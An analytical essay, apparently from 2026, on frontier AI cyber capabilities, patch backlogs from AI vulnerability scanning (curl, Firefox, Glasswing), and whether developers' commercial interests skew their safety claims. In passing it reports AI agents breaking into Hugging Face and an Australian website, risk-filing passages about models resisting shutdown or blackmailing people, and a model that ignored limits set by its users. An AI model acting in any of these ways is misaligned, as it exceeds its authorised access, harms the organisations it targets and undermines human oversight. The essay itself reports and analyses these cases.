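AISI's measurements are a better guide to whether the capability is exclusive. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had a month earlier, and Schneier on Security notes that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. OpenAI had already caught up when Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would do so within six to twelve months.

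Open-weight models are further behind. AISI compared the best of them, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On self-contained puzzles, it did about as well as a model Anthropic released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model from seven months earlier. For models from early to late 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Open-weight models are also much cheaper, and users can easily get around their safeguards, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out.

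If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. Both estimates assume a constant gap, although the gap has been shrinking. AISI says comparable capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

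Such a lead helps defenders, but it is short. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws in hospital software, a seven-month lead would leave about 400 open when attackers caught up, and a four-month lead would leave about 790.

The capability is therefore exclusive only for a while. A leading developer may be weeks ahead of its closest rival and months ahead of models that anybody can run. Whether only OpenAI can currently solve Zero Energy is unknown, because AISI had yet to test other companies' models on it. The limited lead undermines any claim that customers need one particular company's model, but it supports developers' warning that attackers will soon have something similar.

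### Attacks on real organisations

A dangerous capability does no damage until somebody uses it. Many counts of AI-driven attacks come from security companies, most of which also sell protection. The NCSC doesn't sell protection, but as a government agency it has its own reasons to want organisations to take the threat seriously.

In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Organisations in several sectors had encountered software that lets a model operate ordinary hacking tools, look at the results and adjust its next attempt. Some of these attacks took services offline or gave the intruders a foothold. But the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the software made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving them abilities that ordinary criminals lacked.

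Richard Horne, the agency's head, made the same distinction in a speech on 3 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. The agency also thought it highly likely that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware would hit critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast implies that the worst hasn't happened yet.

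Low cost alone can make attacks more common. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run against Zero Energy cost $168. Suppose a criminal had an equally good model without safeguards, and a similar attempt worked against one real company in a hundred. Each success would cost $16,800 on average, so the attacks would be profitable if a typical success brought in more than that. This ignores the criminal's other costs and the risk of arrest, but it suggests why small organisations that were once not worth a skilled intruder's time might become targets.

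The most prominent case so far is the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department detected the attack on 26 November and took several online services down. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. His office said only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). The government had not disclosed who the attackers were, how they got in, or whether an AI agent had run the attack or only helped people carry it out. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that payments continued and that the department had no evidence that personal details had been compromised.

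The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. Each such claim needs the same scrutiny, because an organisation that has just suffered a break-in looks less careless if the intruder used unfamiliar new technology. The British case was also politically useful to Burnham, who cited it when calling for international safeguards on AI.

Official statistics don't yet help much in judging the danger. The NCSC's annual report counts 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. But the NCSC's report covers the year to the end of August 2026, so it misses the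 whole period in which the agency saw AI-assisted attacks rise. Its figures also don't measure how much money victims lost.

The evidence that AI has already raised losses is weak. AI-assisted attacks have very probably become more common in Britain, and some have disrupted services. But none of these sources estimates the extra damage (L in the earlier worked example) or identifies the models the attackers used. The leading developers bear more of the blame if criminals got past the safeguards on Claude or GPT than if they relied on open-weight models.

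The modest damage so far doesn't show that the warnings were exaggerated either. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because it feared what attackers would do with it. If that worked, the damage would be modest even if the warnings were right. But once anybody can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview, restricted access can no longer explain a lack of serious attacks.

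## Whether the defences sold make customers safer

Finding a flaw protects people only after someone has confirmed that it is real and told the software's maintainer, the maintainer has written a patch, and users have installed it. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that repair, rather than discovery, now holds defenders back. Anthropic publishes enough figures to show at which of these steps the flaws accumulate.

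### From a model's report to a patch

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it and about 50 Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The announcement did not include the total number the partners had repaired.

Anthropic also scans open-source software and tracks its findings on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserved some of the May totals. Anthropic (2026) had updated them by 2 November.

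| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Six outside security firms check the model's findings for Anthropic by reproducing them. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009, or 94%, to be real. That rate may not hold for the 31,600 findings they haven't reviewed, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. The model is worse at judging severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical.

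Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had reached maintainers by November. Anthropic blames limited capacity, although some of the rest duplicate earlier reports by others.

Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, or 12%, up from 6% in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217, which *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, whereas the 629 comes from the dashboard's summary. It is unclear why the two differ, though the ledger may lag behind. VulnCheck also divides its 217 by all 37,966 findings, which makes maintainers look slower than they are, because they can't patch flaws they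 haven't been told about.

Even with the higher number, the backlog is growing. Between May and November, maintainers received about 149 reports a week from Anthropic and patched about 23, and the number reported but not patched rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. The true pace may be faster, because Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without a public notice. But some of the counted patches may not have resulted from Anthropic's reports. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company counts any patch made after it sent its report, which would include patches prompted by someone else's report.

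In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier found the May figures suspicious. He thought it weird that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses his concerns. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the report's text that would change if anyone altered a word. When Anthropic later releases the report, outsiders can check that it matches the hash. Once a report has gone to the maintainer, the ledger also shows how serious Claude and any outside reviewers judged the flaw to be, but outsiders can't check those ratings until the details come out.

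### Forty-five reports for curl

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. The maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl joined, and on 5 November they received an email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

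Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the 94% that Anthropic's reviewers found. But only 11% identified a vulnerability. Both sets of figures can be right, because a mistake in the code often endangers nobody. Many of the curl reports describe combinations of options that no real program is likely to use.

This was a hard test for the scanner. Programmers have examined curl unusually closely for decades, the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and Anthropic had rated 44 of the findings as low severity. Other projects probably have worse flaws. Still, Stenberg was also unimpressed when Mythos first scanned curl in the spring. One low-severity flaw survived the maintainers' checks, and he called the hype around the model "primarily marketing", according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos,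 found only one flaw*.

Stenberg wrote that invented vulnerabilities had practically disappeared since the spring, but that the current problem of "high volume, high quality" was much harder. A maintainer can throw out a report of an invented bug, but has to deal with a real one even if it has never troubled a user. The reports run to hundreds of lines, and most of the suggested patches needed human work. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about the 45.

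Curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month in the summer. Bressers (2026) says in *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan* that nothing much happened. A month is short, but this suggests that few of the reports were urgent. The reports kept coming, and on 26 October curl began asking researchers to post those of low or medium severity in public, where more people can help with them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. A flood of reports, all written with some help from AI, has made curl's users a little less safe in this respect. The developers of the models don't bear that risk, although they aren't the only people sending reports.

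Several other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year.

### The Firefox repairs

Mozilla has the staff that curl lacks, and its experience is the best evidence that these tools can help. In April it fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found, of which it had rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* guessed that many were minor, because the official notices credited only three to Claude. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* later explained that the notices group flaws found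 by its own staff into large batches.

Some of the flaws Mozilla described had survived for 15 or 20 years. One involved tables on web pages. Firefox stored a number about each table's layout in 16 bits, which can't hold anything above 65,535. It had a check to keep the number in range, but a special setting for table rows let a page bypass the check by adding more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers had missed this for years, presumably because random inputs rarely combine that setting with so many rows. The model also found ways out of the sandbox, the confined process in which Firefox runs a web page's code. Fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding such escapes.

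A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla rates most flaws by how the program crashes, without building an exploit, so a high rating doesn't mean that it has seen a working attack. An attacker also usually has to combine several flaws to take over a Firefox user's computer, so the 180 flaws don't amount to 180 separate ways of doing so.

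More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier version of Firefox with Opus 4.6. But in the meantime Mozilla had built software around the models to run test cases, discard claims it could not reproduce and remove duplicates, and it credits both the models and that software. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Few projects could hire enough such researchers, so the model can be valuable even if Mozilla is right.

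A hacking contest provides a rare hint that fixing a flaw found by AI prevented harm. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw during safety tests, which Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, where researchers compete to break into current software. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, and nobody broke into the browser. If the patch was the reason, as OpenAI says, several skilled people already had attacks that depended on the flaw, and the patch blocked them. The entrants may have had other reasons, but their withdrawal is better evidence of the effect on attackers than any count of flaws found.

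According to Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Anthropic says that Google has also patched all 62 of the catalogued Chrome flaws that an unreleased Claude model had found. Those flaws included 13 ways to escape Chrome's sandbox.

### OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI's main scanning product is Codex Security, which checks each change programmers make to their code, tries to confirm any flaw in a test environment, and proposes a patch. Over 30 days of a longer private trial, it examined more than 1.2 million changes and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security*. OpenAI said that false alarms had fallen by more than half during the trial, but didn't give the rate.

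By June the product had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had classified another 500,000 or so as fixed by customers. These totals are far larger than Anthropic's 629, but they mostly count easier fixes, because customers were repairing their own code, often soon after writing it, and a finding needn't be a flaw that an attacker could use. OpenAI didn't say how many findings customers had left open, so its figures don't show what share they fixed.

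OpenAI's open-source work allows a better comparison with Anthropic. By August, Patch the Planet had identified 858 issues in 41 projects and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page. One accepted patch for every six issues is far better than Anthropic's one for every 60 possible flaws, probably because engineers at Trail of Bits review every finding before it reaches a maintainer and also write patches. OpenAI says this review is essential because its models still produce many false positives. But human review is slow, and Anthropic has reported flaws to many more projects (680).

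### Patches that have to reach users

None of these figures measures how many users installed the patches. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't measure this. Browsers usually update themselves, but the owner of a medical device generally has to wait for its manufacturer to pass on the patch. Stenberg estimates that curl's library has thirty billion installations, including in cars, fridges and medical devices.

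More patches also mean more work for customers. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing. Anthropic advises organisations to test and install patches faster. A bank can hire people to do that, but a small hospital may fall further behind, while each published patch reveals another flaw that attackers can try against the hospital.

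Changes to a program's design avoid some of this work because they can block flaws that nobody has found yet. In recent years researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with objects that its more privileged code relied on, so Mozilla froze those objects by default instead of fixing each case. The logs later recorded many failed attempts by the AI models to use that route. Anthropic now recommends a similar approach and says that hunting for individual flaws scales poorly, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. After Claude analysed OpenSSH, a widely used tool for logging in to remote computers, the maintainers put about a fifth of its code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in. A count of flaws found would reflect little of the benefit of either change.

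### Whether defenders are winning

In *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities*, a news report on the Firefox repairs, Firefox's technology chief Bobby Holley says that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". He reasons that flaws are finite, so software makers with a model that can find nearly all of them can use it until few are left. Mozilla hasn't reached that point, and said it was still finding more.

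Bressers makes the opposing case that finding flaws now takes much less effort, while fixing them takes as much as ever. Anthropic's growing backlog and curl's experience support this. VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger in September and only 15 more by November, while the models added nearly 12,000 findings.

Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different software. In its first three weeks on sale, Claude Security helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Anthropic says this is because the customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The tools probably help organisations that own their code and have people to repair it. Everyone else depends on other people to make the repairs, as do large companies for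 the open-source components they use.

VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It concludes that the flaws aren't as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. But the number could also be low because maintainers patched the flaws in time, and many of the 442 are recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit them. A comparison with the exploitation rate for similar flaws that people found without AI would make the figure more informative.

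### Counting breaches instead of flaws

An attacker needs only one way in, so the number of repairs can be a poor guide to the losses they prevent. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each of the serious flaws left in a program, independently of the others. With k flaws left, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds one |
|---|---|
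| 100 | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 5% |

Repairing the last few flaws helps a great deal, but repairing the first 50 hardly helps, even though the seller could truthfully advertise those repairs. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why customers should care more about the flaws that remain than about those the tool has found.

The overlap between separate searches can help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one team finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 100, and 50 are on both lists, then the first team found half of what the second did. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 400, of which 150 remain undiscovered. This estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and treats this as a failure, since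 other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. The duplicates may also slightly support Holley's view, because searchers who keep finding the same flaws may be starting to run out of new ones. However, some of the rise could be due to bookkeeping, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

Time to patch is another useful measure, but only if it includes flaws that are still open. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers just those 75, it leaves out the slowest cases. The median for all 530 couldn't yet be known, because fewer than half had a patch.

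The best test would compare breaches among customers with breaches among similar organisations that don't use the product. Neither Anthropic's May update nor OpenAI's June announcements include such a comparison. Glasswing's members would make a poor sample because Anthropic chose them for their importance, and important organisations attract more attacks and have better security staff. A fairer study would admit some applicants by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. If 5% of organisations normally suffered a serious breach in a year and the product halved that rate, the study would need about 900 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the product cut breaches by only a fifth, the study would need about 6,700 in each group. Glasswing has around 200 members, too few for either study, but a product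 as widely used as Codex Security might have enough customers.

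## Whether the commercial stake distorts safety claims

Buyers have to rely heavily on what developers tell them until somebody compares breaches among customers and non-customers. AISI's tests showed that the dangerous capability was real, but a company can still describe the danger as closer, or better controlled, than it is, and may profit from either distortion.

### Reasons to frighten and reasons to reassure

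A developer that sells defensive products gains when customers overestimate the danger. But it earns far more from its general models, and that business benefits when people underestimate the danger, because fear can delay a release, put off investors or lead to new rules.

A simple model gives an idea of how far a purely self-interested developer would bend the truth. Let b be what it gains for each point by which it overstates the danger on a ten-point scale. (If fear costs it money, b is negative.) Large exaggerations are riskier than small ones, so suppose that exaggerating by x points has an expected cost of q·x²/2, where q is higher if the audience can check the claim. The developer then gains

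b·x − q·x²/2

The developer's payoff is greatest when it overstates the danger by b/q, where b is its gain per point of stated danger (negative if it loses) and q is how well its audience can check the claim. Suppose the true danger is 6 and q is 1. A developer that gains 2 per point from security buyers tells them the danger is 8, and one that loses 2 per point with a regulator tells the regulator it is 4. If the buyers were better at checking, so that q was 4, the developer would tell them the danger is 6.5.

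Both audiences hear the same public statement, and in this example the two temptations cancel out. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons made the related point in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker neither audience could trust in private may be credible when both are listening.

Developers can partly escape this discipline by changing which danger they talk about.

| Audience | What a biased developer would tell it |
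|---|---|
| Security buyers | Attacks are imminent, ordinary defences won't hold, and our tools work |
| Investors | Our models are extraordinarily powerful, and we can control them |
| Governments deciding what to fund | The danger is urgent, and defenders need models like ours |
| Governments deciding what to restrict | Our models add little to the danger, and our accidents have ordinary causes |

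An honest developer might make any of these statements, so one that fits the table is only weak evidence of bias. Statements against the developer's interest are more informative.

### The open letter

In the open letter of 27 August 2026, more than a hundred organisations addressed security buyers and governments at once. The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, contains requests for four groups:

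- Every organisation should make defence an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses.
- Security companies should keep testing their defences against frontier models and help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools.
- Governments should pay for defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and speed up the expansion of trusted access programmes.
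- AI developers should provide access, training, hands-on help and "significant funding".

The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) pointed out that the signatories named no sums. OpenAI then pledged $1 billion in September.

Much of the new spending would go to the signatories or to companies like them. A water utility that took the advice would need a capable model and people to test its systems and help with repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic sell such models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that run them, and CrowdStrike sells security software. Other businesses that stood to gain welcomed the letter. Paladin Capital Group (2026), which invests in AI and cybersecurity companies, applauded it. So did the head of CREST, an accreditation body for the security industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in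 AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing, Tech Giants Warn*.

But some of the signatories would mostly be buying defences rather than selling them. CNA's *Major tech companies call for defensive surge to defeat AI-driven hacks* names General Motors, Mastercard, Visa and Capital One among them. A carmaker gains nothing by overpaying for security, so its signature suggests that its managers took the warning seriously. This is weak evidence, because signing didn't require them to spend anything. The signatories also advised organisations to use cheaper models for most of the work and save frontier models for the hardest problems, which would be surprising advice if they only wanted to sell frontier models.

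The omissions fit the theory of bias better. The signatories blamed the coming attacks on "models around the world" and didn't mention that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. They asked developers to fund defences and share what they know about threats, but not to delay a release or pay for the damage their models cause.

The signatories forecast that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which has no models to sell, had warned in June that AI was about to "fundamentally transform" cybersecurity, and the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in Britain that autumn. The signatories' forecast was probably sincere and so far looks broadly right. Their commercial interest is easier to see in the remedies they chose.

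### Ninety-three pages of risks

Companies file an S-1 with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 (28%) to describe risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing (about 15%).

Many journalists found the warnings extraordinary. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlighted passages about models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people, and quoted David Hsu of the Wharton School: "This is not an ordinary technology risk." Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A Reuters article in The Business Times, *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, found a paradox in the draft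 because Anthropic wanted money to build more powerful AI to protect against powerful AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, had the opposite impression. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating the problem of controlling its models as mostly routine, and trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could. He also thought it understated how much it would give up for safety.

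The number of pages a company devotes to risks can't settle this disagreement. American law requires companies to disclose important risks and lets shareholders sue over misleading omissions, so a long list is an easy way for a company to protect itself from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

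A better test is to compare what Anthropic tells different audiences. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned publicly that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. In the S-1, Anthropic repeatedly described dangers as things that "could adversely affect our business". The contrast supports Mowshowitz, though some of it must come from the format, since lawyers write risk factors to describe risks to shareholders.

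There is little sign that investors made Anthropic tone down its warnings. When the draft leaked in September, Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, an Anthropic investor, said people were "just reacting to a draft". The version Anthropic filed in October still contained the draft's most alarming phrase, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The warnings didn't deter buyers either. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million of them instead of 825 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors may have dismissed the warnings as boilerplate or taken the danger as a sign of a powerful product. Mowshowitz suggests another reason, which is that someone choosing between Anthropic's shares and its bonds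 can ignore the possibility that AI kills everyone, because both would then perform identically.

Anthropic therefore risks little by telling investors about extinction. It has more reason to play down medium-sized risks, such as an accident that leads a government to take a model off sale. L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quotes Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, who thought investors should worry about what misbehaving models would mean for the company's growth. Anthropic was still fairly frank about the risks that matter most to shareholders. It disclosed this one in the S-1, including the possibility that another developer's accident could bring sweeping regulation.

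Going public doesn't give Anthropic's outside shareholders much formal control over safety. Michael Hiltzik, in the L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), writes that the seven founders jointly hold a share that always carries 50.1% of the vote. He asks whether that should be comforting and answers "Maybe". An independent trust elects most of the board, but he finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety and the directors elected by the trust tried to intervene.

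Anthropic's bills may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. At the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion, its revenue would be $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than those payments. It was not about to run out of money, since it also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. But with commitments this large, it needs to keep selling its models, and a long pause would be far more expensive than it would have been in 2023.

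### What governments heard

In June, when the American government ordered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, Anthropic complied but argued that the security concerns didn't justify the restrictions, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Yet Anthropic had itself limited access to Mythos 5, and ten days before the order it wrote that nobody had built safeguards robust enough for a general release of such models.

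This matches the prediction in the table for a government deciding what to restrict. Anthropic could answer that Fable 5's block on dual-use security work changed its assessment, and that a company can consistently want to restrict a model itself while thinking an official ban is excessive. Still, in both cases Anthropic took a position that left the decision to itself.

Anthropic's account of its own agents' break-ins also varied. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, pointed to a letter in which the company told Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this explanation. Hindustan Times noted that Anthropic's S-1, by contrast, cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how an AI's autonomy can produce unintended results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*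 reproduces Calvin's list and the reply from Amodei, who conceded that some of the items were mistakes. Anthropic may have changed its mind between the two documents, but the explanation it gave Congress was the one less likely to worry legislators.

Other statements don't fit the table. In June, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block the release of models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic also supported SB 53, a Californian law that requires frontier developers to be more open about safety. OpenAI's record fits the table better. Platformer contrasted Altman's decade of public warnings with OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that would have set safety standards, and with its efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act. A company can believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose a particular bill because it is badly designed, but OpenAI's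 objections have tended to coincide with its interests.

### Western models for defenders

The clearest example of a safety claim that is also a sales pitch came from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, in Dublin on 14 October. She told businesses to consider safety and security before adopting Chinese models, and said that for cybersecurity "you want to be on more Western models". Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, relayed the remark from Bloomberg. Chinese open-weight models are among OpenAI's cheapest competitors, and at the same event Friar described cybersecurity as a big source of future business.

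Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, replied in a state newspaper that commercial competition was "undoubtedly" a factor and that such claims protect OpenAI's market. An unnamed expert told the same newspaper that a model's security depends on how a company installs it, what data it can reach and who controls access, and can't be judged by its developer's nationality. Both have a conflict of interest too, since Xiang represents Chinese industry and both were speaking to a state newspaper.

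The expert's technical point is sound, because a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers need not send any data to China, whereas one that uses OpenAI's service sends its data to OpenAI. But the model itself can also be unsafe. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This finding gives Friar some support, although it concerns an old model from one Chinese company and comes from an American agency.

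In July, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model when American ones refused to help it analyse the attack, which supports the other side of the argument. A defender choosing a model should ask how well it resists manipulation, whether it will do the work and where the data goes. Friar's reported remarks contain no evidence on any of these, so they give a defender little reason to prefer OpenAI.

### When an act is better evidence than a statement

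Anyone can claim to care about safety, so outsiders often look at what a developer gives up. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is much harder for less able people, a degree can reveal ability even if the graduate learned nothing useful. Similarly, holding back a model is evidence of sincerity if a company that cared only about money would have released it.

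Let C be the sales a developer loses by holding back a model, and G what it gains financially, for instance from publicity or lawsuits it avoids. A purely commercial company holds back only if G is greater than C. A sincere one also puts some value V on the harm it prevents, so it holds back if G + V is greater than C. The act distinguishes between them only if

G < C < G + V

Suppose a delay costs $1 billion in sales and brings $500 million in publicity and avoided lawsuits. A purely commercial company releases the model, while a sincere company that also values the prevented harm at $600 million holds it back. But if the developer is so short of chips that a general release would have added only $400 million in sales, both kinds of company hold back, and the delay doesn't show which kind the developer is.

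Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is the most debated example. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards. He said it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone, and that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

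Critics offer more mundane explanations. Altman called the launch marketing, and Schneier thought Anthropic lacked the resources for a general release. According to Platformer, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an April memo to staff that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not acquiring enough computing power. Dresser works for a rival and in the same memo accused Anthropic of building its story on fear, so her claim is weak evidence on its own. But Anthropic did sign very large computing deals with Amazon in April and with SpaceX's AI subsidiary from May onwards, just before the general release. The timing fits a shortage of computing power as well as Amodei's account.

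But a shortage alone doesn't explain what Anthropic did. A commercial company with too few chips would normally raise its price and sell to whoever would pay most. Anthropic instead gave selected partners up to $100 million in credits. It also kept the model off general sale after OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, which did about as well in AISI's simulated attack, so the delay probably lost Anthropic some customers. But giving famous companies free access is good publicity, and a model that helped criminals could have led to lawsuits and new rules.

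The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic was sincere. If we guess that a sincere company had a 90% chance of holding back and one motivated by profit had a 50% chance, an observer who started at even odds should end up about 64% confident that Anthropic was sincere. Someone who finds the chip shortage a more convincing explanation for the delay should raise their confidence less.

Anthropic's biology filters may be better evidence, because they attract less publicity and cost money every day. Amodei wrote that they block so much legitimate research that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own looser rules. All of these companies presumably fear lawsuits over a biological attack, yet the competitors apparently use weaker filters, which suggests that legal exposure alone doesn't explain Anthropic's strictness. The claim comes from Amodei, but outsiders can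 check rivals' advertising.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training or shelved releases several times in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly in safety tests.

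The pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay because they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company. Another break-in while governments were watching could have been very expensive. In September, for example, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a public website in their country, and called the incident very serious. A company that cared only about money might well have paused too, and two weeks is a small part of a year's training.

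Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra presumably cost OpenAI more, since it delayed a flagship product in a close race. But ordinary quality control could have led to the same decision. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the problem was that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had set, and few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. OpenAI also had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for AISI's tests by 1 December, which suggests that it lost months of sales at most.

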